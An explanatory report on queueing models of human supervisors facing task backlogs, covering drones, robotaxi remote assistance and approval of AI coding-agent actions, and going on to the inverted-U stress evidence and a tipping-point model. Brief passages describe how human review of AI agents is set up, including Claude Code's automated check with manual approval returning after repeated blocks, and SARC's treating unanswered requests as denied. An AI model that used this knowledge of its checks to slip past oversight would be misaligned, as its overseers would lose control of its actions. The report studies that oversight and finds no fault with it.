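# Task backlogs under overload in human supervision of autonomous systems

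## Background: supervisors, task queues and how a backlog forms

In supervisory control, a computer does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets the goals, follows progress and steps in when the computer needs help. Companies run drones, driverless cars and software agents (programs that carry out multi-step jobs, such as writing and testing code) this way. One person often supervises several systems, so requests for attention can arrive faster than the person can answer them. The unanswered requests form a backlog.

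Sheridan and Verplanck proposed the concept of supervisory control in 1978, according to a Taylor & Francis chapter on automation, along with a ten-level scale from fully manual to fully automatic work. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described two nested control loops. In the lower loop, a computer measures the process and corrects it. In the upper loop, a human operator sends commands to that computer and reads its reports. The operator has six functions: planning, giving the commands, monitoring their execution, noticing when the machine fails or finishes, intervening in emergencies, and learning from experience. A single station often coordinates many automatic subsystems and divides its time among them, which makes a queue possible. Sheridan, in *Automation*, thought it unreasonable to expect a single model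 for all six functions, and queueing models cover only work that arrives as separate requests.

### Drones, cars and software agents

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a profile in MIT Technology Review, describes a remote pilot at the delivery company FlyTrex in Texas who supervises up to ten drones at once and flies none of them by hand. When the wind picked up seconds after a take-off, he stepped in and brought the drone back. In other designs, the drone requests the operator's attention. *Human-in-the-loop vehicle routing policies for dynamic environments* (Savla, Temple and Frazzoli, 2008) models surveillance drones that fly to a target, send a request and wait there until an operator is free. The drone cannot move on to its next target until the operator has watched the video and classified the current one as friend or foe.

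Remote supervision of driverless cars works mostly by request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for 3,000 robotaxis, or some 43 vehicles per agent. The agents answer specific requests, for instance about how to get through a construction zone, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) explained, and do not watch the cars continuously. The car's software can use or reject their advice, and it keeps processing new information while a request is open. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the software resolves the vast majority of such situations without assistance, so a request can lapse before anyone answers it.

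Among software agents, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is a well-documented case. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file write and every command. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users could not start a large job and walk away. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it estimated that each developer faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions per day. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default on several of its plans. Manual approval returns when the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Human review follows much the same sequence across such products. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review step that pauses the action, presents the context to the reviewer, records the decision and then lets the agent resume.

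### The basic quantities

A task is one request, alarm or decision that needs an operator's attention. The arrival rate is the number of new tasks per minute. The service time is the time an operator spends on a task, excluding any time the task waited beforehand. Capacity is the highest rate at which an operator or team can finish tasks in given conditions. For example, an operator who needs 30 seconds for the average task has a capacity of 2 tasks per minute. Utilization is the share of time the operator is busy with tasks. It equals the arrival rate divided by capacity as long as the operator keeps up. The backlog is all the tasks that have arrived but are not yet finished, including the one in progress.

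One event may produce several tasks, which complicates counting arrivals. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports on a US Navy simulation in which one person defends an oil platform with a mixed team of air, surface and underwater vehicles. For each unknown contact, the operator assigns a surface vehicle to identify it, then looks at the picture once the vehicle arrives. If the contact is an enemy, the operator assigns an underwater vehicle and orders the attack when that vehicle arrives. A single enemy contact therefore produces four tasks, spread over time, and some tasks can return to an earlier stage before they leave the system.

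The arrival rate for driverless cars is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven American companies the office wrote to in 2026 refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Without the arrival rate and the service time, nobody outside Waymo can use its ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 vehicles to work out how busy the agents are.

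Two relations tie these quantities together. The first is a simple balance:

**change in backlog = arrivals − completions**

*Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) models the backlog one task at a time, for an operator who judges camera feeds. Each finished task lowers the backlog by one, and the tasks that arrive in the meantime raise it by the arrival rate times the service time. The backlog cannot fall below zero. If each task takes half a minute and 1.5 tasks arrive a minute, an average of 0.75 new tasks arrive during each task, so the backlog shrinks by a quarter of a task each time. At 4 arrivals a minute, an average of two new tasks arrive for each one finished, so the backlog grows by one each time.

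The second relation is Little's law, after the operations researcher John Little:

**average backlog = arrival rate × average time in the system**

By Little's law, if 1.8 tasks arrive per minute and nine are open on average, a task spends an average of five minutes in the system, from arrival to completion. The law holds regardless of the order in which tasks are handled or how irregularly they arrive, so it is useful to a control-room manager who can count open requests but has not timed them. It applies only when the system is stable over the long run, because the number of open tasks has no steady average while a backlog keeps growing.

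### Why delay rises before capacity is reached

If tasks arrived exactly every 40 seconds and each took exactly 30 seconds, no task would ever wait. Real tasks arrive irregularly, and some take much longer than others. When several arrive close together, a queue forms, and the operator can clear it only with spare capacity (capacity minus the arrival rate). Idle time during an earlier lull does not help, because the operator cannot work on tasks that do not exist yet. The smaller the spare capacity, the longer each queue lasts and the more likely it is that another cluster of tasks will arrive before the operator has caught up.

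The simplest model of this, which queueing theorists write as M/M/1, has a single operator, tasks that arrive at random at a constant average rate, and service times that follow an exponential distribution (many short ones, a few long ones). Its result is short:

**mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)**

For a capacity of 2 tasks a minute it gives the following values.

| Arrivals per minute | Utilization | Mean wait before service (min) | Mean time in the system (min) | Average backlog (tasks) |
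|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 9.5 | 10 | 19 |

Raising the arrival rate from 1.8 to 1.9 tasks a minute adds less than 6% to the operator's work but doubles the delay. The operator is still free 5% of the time at the higher rate. The service time is unchanged, and almost all of the delay is time tasks spend waiting in the queue.

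How steep the rise is depends on how much the tasks vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical study of people who review AI-generated work, apply a more general formula that also covers other distributions of service time:

**mean wait = [utilization / (1 − utilization)] × [(1 + v) / 2] × mean service time**

The term *v* measures variability and equals the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. For exponential service times *v* is 1, and adding the service time to the formula gives the M/M/1 result. If every task took exactly 30 seconds, *v* would be 0 and the average wait at 1.9 arrivals a minute would halve to 4.75 minutes. If most tasks were quick but an occasional one was very long, so that *v* was 4, the wait would be almost 24 minutes with the same average service time. Once utilization reaches 1, the average wait grows without bound.

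The steep rise also appears in more elaborate models. Savla and colleagues derived a minimum for the time to classify a target when operators are under heavy load. It too has (1 − utilization) in the denominator, even though they assumed that an idle drone is already on the spot whenever a target appears. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing software agents, models a team of several operators. Its mean wait is the probability that a new request has to wait, divided by the team's spare capacity. The framework compares this wait with the time within which an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, human review comes too late. When no operator can take up a request in time, *SARC* requires the system to treat the action as denied. This is an example of a safe default, which is what an autonomous system does by itself when no human answer comes in time. The safe default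 for driverless cars is often to pull over.

All these formulas assume that tasks arrive independently of one another. That is questionable, because a single event can stop many cars at once, as happened to robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025. An early paper, *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019), calculates staffing levels for a remote support centre where requests arrive in large batches. When requests arrive this way, the average load over a quiet week is a poor predictor of the load in the worst ten minutes.

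### A ten-minute burst

Suppose an operator can finish 2 tasks a minute and normally receives 1.5, ignoring random variation. For ten minutes, tasks arrive at 4 a minute. The operator finishes 20 of the 40, which adds 20 tasks to the backlog. When arrivals return to 1.5 a minute, the operator has spare capacity of 0.5 tasks a minute, so clearing the extra 20 takes 40 minutes.

The disturbance lasts five times as long as the burst itself. If the operator works in order of arrival, a task that arrives at the end of the burst waits ten minutes. Another 60 tasks arrive at the normal rate over the next 40 minutes, and nearly all of them also wait, although they were not part of the burst. The time needed to clear the backlog, like the delay in the table, depends on the operator's spare capacity. If tasks normally arrived at 1.8 a minute, the backlog of 20 tasks would take 100 minutes to clear,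 and at 1.9 a minute it would take 200.

So far capacity has stayed at 2. Suppose the overload slows the operator, through haste, fatigue or the effort of keeping track of many open requests, and capacity has fallen to 1.4 by the end of the burst. Arrivals have returned to 1.5, which the operator handled without difficulty an hour before, but the backlog now grows by 0.1 tasks a minute and never clears. After another hour it stands at 26.

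A moderate drop in capacity is enough to prevent recovery. At 1.4 tasks a minute, each task takes about 43 seconds instead of 30, and the backlog cannot shrink if tasks take 40 seconds or more. A milder slowdown, to 1.7 tasks a minute, would lengthen the recovery from 40 minutes to 100.

### Three kinds of backlog

In the original example, where capacity stays at 2, the backlog is temporary. Arrivals exceed capacity for a while, then fall below it, and the operator catches up without help. A temporary backlog can still do harm, because a request that waits ten minutes may be worthless by the time someone opens it.

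In a lasting overload, the usual arrival rate exceeds the operator's maximum capacity. If 2.1 tasks arrive per minute and the operator can finish at most 2, the backlog grows by 0.1 tasks per minute, even without a burst of arrivals. Emptying the queue once helps only briefly, because tasks still arrive faster than the operator can finish them.

A backlog is self-reinforcing when its growth lowers the finishing rate or raises the arrival rate, making the backlog grow further. The operator who has slowed to 1.4 tasks a minute has such a backlog if it is keeping the operator slow. When fresh, the same person can comfortably handle the arrival rate. If someone removed the 20 extra tasks and the operator's speed recovered, normal work could resume at the usual arrival rate, whereas under a lasting overload it could not.

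Arrivals can behave in a similar way. Bartolucci and Vivo include errors that slip through review and come back later as correction work. In the example, if a quarter of all finished tasks came back, 1.5 new tasks a minute would become 2 arrivals a minute, which would use up the spare capacity. A fixed share of returning tasks only adds load, but if the share rises with congestion, the added load becomes self-reinforcing. The share might rise because, as Bartolucci and Vivo show, a rational reviewer who takes delay into account will check fewer drafts, and check them less thoroughly, when other tasks are waiting. This result is about an ideal reviewer and is not an observation of real ones.

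A manager cannot tell lasting overload from a self-reinforcing backlog by counting open tasks, since the count grows by 0.1 a minute in both examples. The manager has to compare the current arrival rate with the rate at which the same operators can finish tasks when they are fully occupied but not yet overwhelmed. Ordinary completion figures can understate that rate, because an operator who finished 1.5 tasks a minute on a quiet day may have had nothing more to do.

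The standard formulas treat capacity as fixed, so the 20 extra tasks are cleared in 40 minutes. The backlog that never clears depends on capacity falling under overload. That fits the inverted-U curve often drawn for workload and performance, in which output rises to a peak and then falls, but an operator under pressure could also speed up. Srivastava and colleagues model this trade-off, in which spending less time per task clears the queue faster but makes a wrong decision more likely. Whether overload reduces capacity, and by enough to push it below the usual arrival rate, is an empirical question about human performance.

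## The performance peak: does an overloaded operator slow down?

In one version of the ten-minute burst, the backlog never cleared because overload had cut the operator's capacity from 2 tasks a minute to 1.4. Many models of human supervision include a more general form of this assumption, in which the rate of correctly finished tasks rises with workload, reaches a peak and then falls. The performance peak is the workload at which this rate is highest, and the falling branch is the part of the curve beyond it.

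The rising part of the curve is unsurprising, since an operator with few tasks can finish only a few. The falling part is a much stronger claim, because it requires that an operator who always has a task at hand finish fewer tasks correctly per minute than before.

### What counts as a slowdown

For an operator who is never idle, the rate in question is:

**correct tasks per minute = share of tasks done correctly / service time in minutes**

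Siew's MIT master's thesis, *Task Allocation Policies for State Dependent Queues* (2011), defines "useful throughput" as the long-run average number of correct tasks per unit of time and treats every task as either right or wrong. By this measure, performance can keep rising with workload even as errors increase. For example, an operator who takes 30 seconds per task and gets 95% right completes 1.9 correct tasks a minute. If the operator hurries under pressure, taking 24 seconds per task and getting only 85% right, the error rate triples but useful throughput rises to about 2.1 correct tasks a minute. At that speed, useful throughput would fall below its original level only if accuracy dropped under 76%.

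Growing delays are even weaker evidence of a slowdown, because delays rise steeply near full utilization even when the operator's speed never changes. Strain is also different from slowing down. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, uses "workload" for the load on an operator's mental processes, both cognitive and emotional. People can feel that load grow while they finish as much work as before. Output can also level off without falling. The operator can then still clear the backlog from a burst of tasks, provided this steady output exceeds the usual arrival rate.

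### How an experiment on mice became a law about stress

The claim that performance falls past a peak is usually based on the Yerkes-Dodson law, named after two American psychologists who published an experiment in 1908. Teigen (2017) describes the experiment in *En artikkel for alle årstider* ("An article for all seasons"). Mice had to choose between a white passage and a black one, and the black one gave them a mild electric shock. The first four mice needed almost three weeks, at ten trials a day, to learn to avoid the black passage altogether. Four new mice learned twice as fast with a stronger current, but when the current was stronger still, the mice took nearly as long as the first group.

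Yerkes and Dodson then let more light into the cage, which made the two passages easier to tell apart. The mice learned faster, and learned fastest at the strongest of five shock levels, so the curve had no falling branch. When the experimenters dimmed the light, the falling branch came back, and the mice learned fastest at a weaker shock.

These experiments varied the punishment for a wrong choice and measured how quickly an animal learned. They did not test workload, which is the problem for a control-room operator who already knows the task but has too much of it. Nieuwenhuis (2024), in *Arousal and performance*, counts only two to four mice per condition, and *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* (2005) notes that the 1908 paper contained no statistical analysis. According to Nieuwenhuis, a later re-analysis that defined learning speed differently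 found a straight line instead of a curve for the difficult task.

Until the 1950s, psychologists used the name "Yerkes-Dodson law" for a narrower finding, that the best shock level is lower for harder tasks. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb then proposed that performance peaks at a middle level of arousal, the brain's general state of activation. Nieuwenhuis suggests "Hebb's curve" as the proper name for this relationship. Teigen recounts that Hans Eysenck in London, not Hebb, claimed Yerkes and Dodson as forerunners of the idea. Textbooks later merged the three curves of 1908 into one and relabeled its axes "arousal" or "stress" and "performance".

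Teigen had attacked this practice in a 1994 article, *Yerkes-Dodson: A law for all seasons*. He listed what psychologists had put on the horizontal axis (punishment, drive, motivation, emotionality, arousal, stress, anxiety) and on the vertical one (learning, coping, efficiency, quality, problem solving, memory). A law whose terms can change this much is hard to refute. If performance improves with stress, a defender can place the data to the left of the peak, and if it declines, to the right. Teigen quotes the psychologist Peter Hancock's remark that the inverted U "never saw a data set it could not explain". The curve can predict how an overloaded operator will perform only if someone has specified beforehand where the peak lies.

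The criticism did little to slow the law's spread. Teigen reviewed the more than 200 works that cite his article and found that most misuse it, commonly as support for the law. One cites it to address how much workload is too much. Doubts about the law persist in other fields. *From mice to music* (2026), a historical critique of the idea that musicians play best at medium arousal, reports a lack of empirical support for it.

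Hebb's curve has held up better than the mouse data. Nieuwenhuis describes a 2024 experiment by Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues as the most extensive test in humans so far. Each participant completed about 3,500 trials across six tasks, which involved detecting or telling apart faint sounds and images. The experimenters used pupil width just before each trial as a sign of arousal. Participants were fastest and most accurate at medium pupil width in both hearing and vision, and the pattern largely remained after a correction for time spent on the task.

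This is good evidence that performance peaks at an intermediate level of arousal, but the participants' arousal varied on its own. Nobody gave them more work, and no tasks piled up. Applying the result to a backlog requires assuming that waiting tasks raise arousal, and that they raise it past the peak. Nieuwenhuis points out that people rarely reach extreme arousal in a psychology laboratory. Laboratory studies could therefore easily miss a real decline in performance past the peak, and they don't show how steep it would be under serious pressure.

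### The case for urgent tasks

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models organisations that collapse under an accumulation of ordinary interruptions, and the model depends on the falling branch of the curve. Rudolph and Repenning answered critics by arguing that studies that fail to find the curve often look at chronic burdens, such as an unclear role at work, over weeks or months. They said that studies tend to support the curve when people must deal with interruptions within minutes or at most a few hours. They added that the evidence is stronger when performance is measured as the rate of correct responses, relying on Miller's 1978 survey of experiments in which people received information at increasing speed and correct responses first rose and then fell.

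They also offered reasons why a backlog should slow people down. Remembering which tasks are still open takes attention away from the current one. Under time pressure, people fix on one interpretation of the situation and overlook evidence against it, or fail to recall something they know well. More open tasks also bring more conflicts between goals, such as speed and safety.

This argument depends heavily on how performance is defined. In Rudolph and Repenning's model, a task handled wrongly stays in the backlog until someone gets it right. An operator who completes 2 tasks a minute but gets 30% of them wrong therefore clears only 1.4 a minute, which is the reduced capacity in the burst example. Errors alone can thus produce a falling branch, with no change in service time, provided they are discovered at once and return to the same operator. A garbled reply to a control tower comes back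 within seconds, but a drone operator who mistakes a friend for a foe may never see the case again, in which case the queue shortens just as it would after a correct answer.

For direct evidence, Rudolph and Repenning drew on two disasters. In 1977 two airliners collided on the runway at Tenerife after a string of small disruptions, and 583 people died. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, with seven minutes to judge an approaching aircraft during a gun battle, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In both cases, crews made fatal errors under a heavy load of competing demands. But neither case includes a count of tasks finished per minute, so they can't show a peak in that rate. Miller's experiments are closer to a direct test, but they varied how fast information arrived, not how many tasks were already waiting.

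### Noticing that a vehicle needs help

Experiments with simulated drones allow delays to be examined more closely, because the software records when each task appears and when the operator acts. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) divided a vehicle's waiting time into three parts: any time in the queue behind other vehicles, the time the operator takes to work out what to do with it, and any time before the operator notices a problem. They attributed this last delay, which can run from seconds to minutes, to a loss of situation awareness. It was the largest source of waiting in their simulation.

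*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment with 74 participants that tested whether the delay in noticing depends on utilization. Delays were longer at high utilization. Nehme's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2009), describes in detail what is evidently the same experiment. Each participant supervised five simulated vehicles over the internet for ten minutes. When a vehicle reached its destination, the participant panned and zoomed a camera image to find a given object. Meanwhile, danger zones appeared on the map, and the participant had to steer vehicles around them. Most participants were young men, ten of the 74 had worked with unmanned vehicles before, and the best scorer won a $200 gift certificate.

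Nehme measured the time from the moment a danger zone fell across a vehicle's path to the participant's response. He split each session into four periods of two and a half minutes, calculated how busy the participant had been in each, and grouped the results in bands of ten percentage points. There were three kinds of team, from five identical drones (the busiest) to a mix of three vehicle types (the quietest). The significant differences between bands were these:

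| Team | Slower to respond at a utilization of | Than at |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle type | 70–80% and 80–90% | 60–70% |
| Two vehicle types | 80–90% and 30–40% | 40–70% |
| Three vehicle types | 80–90% | 40–70% |
| Three vehicle types | 60–70% | 30–40% |

Responses were slower at high utilization in all three teams, although the overall effect in the busiest team fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). At low utilization, participants with two vehicle types were also slow, consistent with the inverted U, but those with three types responded faster at 30–40% utilization than at 60–70%.

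An operator who is slow to notice a danger zone can still finish as many tasks per minute by working on other tasks in the meantime, however bad the consequences for the vehicle. Output falls only when attention lapses so badly that the operator sits idle, or keeps searching the display, while tasks are waiting.

### Time per task, and tasks per minute

On average, participants in Nehme's experiment did not take longer on the search task itself when they were busier. They took 27.6 seconds in the quietest team, where they were busy 53.7% of the time, 24.4 seconds in the middle team, where they were busy 63.9% of the time, and 24.3 seconds in the busiest team. Participants with time to spare seem to have used it. Nehme warned against inferring a cause, because the experiment was not designed to test for one. Still, these averages offer no support for a decline in performance at higher workloads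 within this range.

The scores, by contrast, show a peak in correctly finished work at about 60–70% utilization, where the theory requires one. Nehme pooled the teams, corrected for the type of team and the stage of the session, and compared the number of correctly identified targets across utilization bands. Participants scored higher at 60–70% than at 30–40% or 70–80%, and lower at 80–90% than at 70–80%.

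But slow work can produce the same pattern even if workload has no effect. Suppose four search tasks arrive in 150 seconds. A participant who needs 24 seconds for each is busy 64% of the time. One who needs 33 seconds is busy 88% of the time and has less time left for a fifth task. The slower participant falls in a high utilization band with a low score, even though being busy didn't slow either of them down. Nehme observed the utilization participants reached rather than assigning it, and that level depends partly on their own speed. Scores did drop, but it is unclear how much of the drop comes from workload.

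The same question hangs over the most explicit curve in this research. Siew reproduces measurements from earlier work, in which people classified targets for drones, and their decision times trace a U when plotted against utilization. To illustrate the shape, Siew uses a formula for the average service time in seconds, in which *x* is utilization as a fraction:

**service time = 229*x*² − 267*x* + 99**

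Task time is shortest, at about 21 seconds, when utilization is 58%. The right-hand column below gives the number of tasks an operator would finish per minute of actual work at that speed.

| Utilization | Service time (s) | Tasks per working minute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 21.2 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 24.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 32.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 44.2 | 1.4 |

In the formula, the operator's speed halves between 60% and 90% utilization, which would be more than enough to produce the backlog that never clears. But the formula is an illustration, and the measurements behind it again sort decisions by how busy people happened to be. In *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, Frazzoli and Savla (2012) built a theory on service times that depend on past utilization, and described their own evidence from human operators as preliminary.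 Siew ran an experiment with multiple-choice word analogies and concluded that controlling the workload improved performance. However, Siew separated participants whose service time responded to workload from those whose error rate did, a difference that a single curve for everyone would hide.

Because slow workers can look busy, an experimenter has to set the workload. Nehme reports an earlier experiment that came close to this. Participants directed simulated ground vehicles through a maze for eight minutes and collected objects, each using two, four, six and eight vehicles. Scores rose up to six vehicles, but adding two more made no significant difference to the score or to utilization. This plateau does not rule out a fall at ten or twelve vehicles. A larger fleet also did not necessarily mean more frequent requests, because a vehicle generates no new tasks while it waits for help.

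Siew cites some evidence from outside the laboratory, in research on job shops, which are workshops that make varied orders in small numbers. When managers limited the amount of work on the floor, orders went through faster, in one case by 40% to 50%. This result is equally compatible with a performance peak, where workers speed up when less work is waiting, and with no change in the workers' speed. By Little's law, having fewer orders on the floor shortens the average time each one spends there, even if output stays constant.

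### The 70% limit

Many designers of drone systems follow a rule of thumb that an operator should not be busy more than 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell state that operators perform significantly worse beyond this level, citing three earlier works. Nehme attributes the limit to Cummings and Guerlain (2007) and to Schmidt (1978), and rejects any team design that would keep its operator busy beyond it.

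Nehme's own measurements fit the 70% figure only loosely. The score was better at 60–70% than in the higher bands, which agrees with a limit near 70%. But in the two quieter teams, the delay in noticing danger zones stood out only at 80–90%, and in the quietest team it was already longer at 60–70% than at 30–40%. A fixed limit for all kinds of work would not produce this pattern.

The limit also depends on how utilization is measured. Nehme counted the time participants spent interacting with the display but not the time they spent watching it, and the records could not always capture the time they spent deciding before they rerouted a vehicle. An operator at a recorded 70% may therefore have very little attention to spare. Including time spent watching and thinking would give a higher percentage for the same operator at the same moment, so the limit applies to another control room only if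 both measure utilization in the same way.

Whether performance gets "worse" also depends on how it is measured. In the simple queue from the background section, the average service time stays at 30 seconds, but the mean wait before service rises from 45 seconds at 60% utilization to 70 seconds at 70% and two minutes at 80%. Measured by waiting time, performance deteriorates quickly somewhere around 70%, even though the operator never slows down. In Nehme's simulation of a team of identical drones, going from six drones to seven, both beyond the 70% limit, lengthened the average wait for a search by 32% but still raised the number of correctly identified objects by 2.5%.

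70% is a sensible staffing rule because it leaves spare capacity for bursts and a chance to clear a backlog in reasonable time. The claim that performance peaks at 70% is poorly founded, because the same staffing advice would be right even if there were no peak.

### Backlog, recent work and strain

In research on the curve, "workload" means at least three different quantities. One is the current backlog, the tasks still open relative to the time available for them, which is what Rudolph and Repenning mean. Another is recent utilization, the share of the last minutes or hours that the operator spent working, as in the drone experiments. The third is the operator's strain or arousal, which researchers infer from questionnaires or from signs such as pupil width.

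An operator's backlog, recent utilization and feeling of stress can differ widely. An operator who starts a shift with 20 requests on the screen has a large backlog and no recent work. A colleague who has kept up with a steady stream of requests for two hours has a utilization near 100% and an almost empty queue. Either of them may feel calm or harried. If the backlog slows people down, the first operator starts slowly and would speed up as soon as someone took the 20 requests away. If recent work slows people down, the second operator is the slow one, and a break would help even while requests pile up. These two assumptions lead to different models of how a backlog reinforces itself, one with a tipping point in the number of open tasks and one with a capacity that depends on rest.

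There is good evidence from brief perceptual decisions that performance falls when arousal rises past its best level, and Nieuwenhuis cites earlier findings that this level is higher for easier tasks. Linking this to overload would require evidence, now missing, that a growing queue pushes trained operators past their best level. There is also no reason to expect the same queue to affect beginners and veterans alike.

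One experiment with mostly inexperienced participants gives consistent evidence that people notice new problems later when their recent utilization is high. There is also suggestive evidence that they finish fewer tasks, but it is confounded with their natural speed. A utilization percentage also doesn't show how the work was spread over time. Seventy per cent utilization in short stretches with pauses may burden an operator differently from an hour of continuous work followed by 25 minutes of rest. In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis therefore varied both utilization and the intervals of work and rest in a simulated air traffic task.

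Utilization is also limited as a measure of overload because it cannot exceed 100%. An operator who is busy every minute has the same utilization with five requests waiting as with fifty, so a curve of speed against utilization gives the same speed in both cases. The comparisons Nehme reports stop at the 80–90% band, so they do not cover operators whom a lasting backlog keeps fully busy.

The current backlog matters most for whether a backlog reinforces itself, but the claim that performance falls as it grows has the weakest support. The psychological reasons for expecting a fall are plausible, and the accidents fit them, but even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Siew writes that a worker may speed up when the queue grows, or "may get flustered and become less efficient". A direct test would give operators the same tasks and the same recent work, vary only how many waiting requests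 they can see, and count the correct answers per minute.

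## When a growing backlog slows the operator: the tipping point

In Rudolph and Repenning's 2002 model, pressure comes from the tasks still waiting. The model's main result is that the backlog left by a burst of tasks clears without help if it is smaller than a threshold, but keeps growing if it is larger.

### From waiting tasks to stress

The model is about "interruptions", which Rudolph and Repenning define as unexpected outside events that stop a person from completing an action, a line of thought or a plan. They include only routine interruptions, for which the organisation already has a suitable response, and measure each one by the number of mental steps needed to resolve it. For an experienced air traffic controller, a new aircraft on the approach path takes a few steps, and an aircraft with severe mechanical problems takes many. Each step corresponds to a small task, and the stock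 of "interruptions pending" corresponds to the backlog.

Interruptions arrive, join the stock and leave it when someone resolves them correctly. Three formulas link the size of the stock to the speed of the work:

**desired rate = backlog / desired time**

**stress = desired rate / normal rate**

**completion rate = normal rate × effect of stress**

The desired time is how quickly people want to clear everything now waiting. Rudolph and Repenning set it to one minute, and the normal rate to 10 interruptions a minute. Stress is the rate needed to clear the backlog in the desired time, divided by the normal rate, and does not measure how anyone feels. With 10 interruptions pending, people have to work at their normal rate, so stress is 1. With 20 pending, they would have to work twice as fast, so stress is 2.

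The formula includes the desired time, so a tight deadline raises stress just as a long backlog does. Halving the desired time doubles the stress for the same number of waiting tasks. Rudolph and Repenning had in mind the Dutch crew at Tenerife, who wanted to take off before their permitted duty time ran out.

Rudolph and Repenning model the effect of stress as a multiplier in the shape of an inverted U. They took this shape from the Yerkes-Dodson law and did not estimate it from records of people at work. They added feedback to the curve. In a control room, the tasks an operator failed to finish ten minutes ago add to the current pressure. In a laboratory, by contrast, the experimenter sets a fixed level of stress for each condition, so a participant who falls behind does not face more stress as a result.

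### How a disturbance shrinks or grows

Suppose tasks arrive as fast as the operator completes them, and then a few extra tasks come in. On the rising branch of the curve, the larger backlog raises stress, and the operator speeds up. Completions exceed arrivals, so the backlog shrinks until the two rates match again. On the falling branch, the same extra tasks slow the operator down. Completions drop below arrivals, the backlog grows, and the operator slows down further.

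When tasks arrive at a rate below the peak of the curve, the completion rate equals the arrival rate at two sizes of backlog, one on each branch. The smaller backlog is stable, because the backlog returns to that size after a small disturbance. The larger one is the tipping point, and it is unstable. A backlog of exactly that size would stay constant, but one more task would make it grow and one fewer would let it shrink back to the smaller size. Rudolph and Repenning borrowed the term from models of infectious disease, where it is the number of infected people needed to turn an outbreak into an epidemic.

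The slope of the curve determines how fast a small deviation from either crossing shrinks or grows:

**rate of change of the deviation = −slope × deviation**

The deviation dies away if the slope is positive. If the slope is negative, the deviation grows at a rate proportional to its size, so it grows slowly just beyond the tipping point and faster later.

### The conditions for a tipping point

The argument for a self-reinforcing backlog has four premises:

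1. Unfinished tasks stay in the backlog until someone completes them.
2. Pressure on the operator grows with the backlog.
3. Enough pressure lowers the completion rate, and lowers it below the arrival rate.
4. A disturbance pushes the backlog past the upper crossing of arrivals and completions.

If all four hold, the backlog continues to grow after arrivals have returned to normal.

An operator has a tipping point only if a growing backlog can push the completion rate below the usual arrival rate. Rudolph and Repenning state this condition more loosely, requiring only that mounting stress eventually degrade performance. Suppose an operator's completion rate peaks at 2 tasks a minute and then falls, but never below 1.6 however many tasks are waiting. If tasks usually arrive at 1.5 a minute, this operator has no tipping point and recovers from a burst of any size, but at 1.8 arrivals a minute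 the same operator does have one.

The tipping point depends on how far the completion rate falls when many tasks are waiting, and it does not require the rising branch. An operator who works at a steady 2 tasks a minute with up to ten tasks waiting, and slows down only beyond that, has the same upper crossing as one who starts slowly and speeds up.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the model works. An operator's completions per minute follow the formula

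**completions per minute = 2*u* · exp(1 − *u*), where *u* = backlog / 10**

Here *u* is the stress of an operator whose normal rate is 2 tasks a minute and who wants to clear the waiting tasks within five minutes. The completion rate peaks at 2 tasks a minute, when 10 tasks are waiting. The two right-hand columns give the change in the backlog per minute, ignoring random variation.

| Tasks waiting | Completions per minute | Change at 1.5 arrivals a minute | Change at 1.8 arrivals a minute |
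|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | +0.61 | +0.91 |
| 4.2 | 1.50 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 6.1 | 1.80 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 15.3 | 1.80 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 18 | 1.62 | −0.12 | +0.18 |
| 19.6 | 1.50 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 22 | 1.33 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| 30 | 0.81 | +0.69 | +0.99 |

At 1.5 arrivals a minute, the stable backlog is about 4.2 tasks and the tipping point is about 19.6. If 14 extra tasks arrive at once, the backlog jumps to 18.2. The operator is well past the peak and works more slowly than with 10 tasks waiting, but still finishes 1.6 tasks a minute, slightly more than arrive. The backlog shrinks, which lets the operator speed up. The backlog falls to 10 tasks after 28 minutes and to 5 after 42 minutes.

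If 17 extra tasks arrive, the backlog jumps to 21.2 and the operator finishes only 1.38 tasks a minute. In the first ten minutes the backlog grows by fewer than two tasks, which an observer could easily mistake for random variation. It reaches 30 after 26 minutes and about 70 after an hour, by which time the operator is finishing almost no tasks.

An operator can therefore still recover after passing the peak. In this example, an operator with between 10 and 19.6 waiting tasks is overloaded and slow but still catching up.

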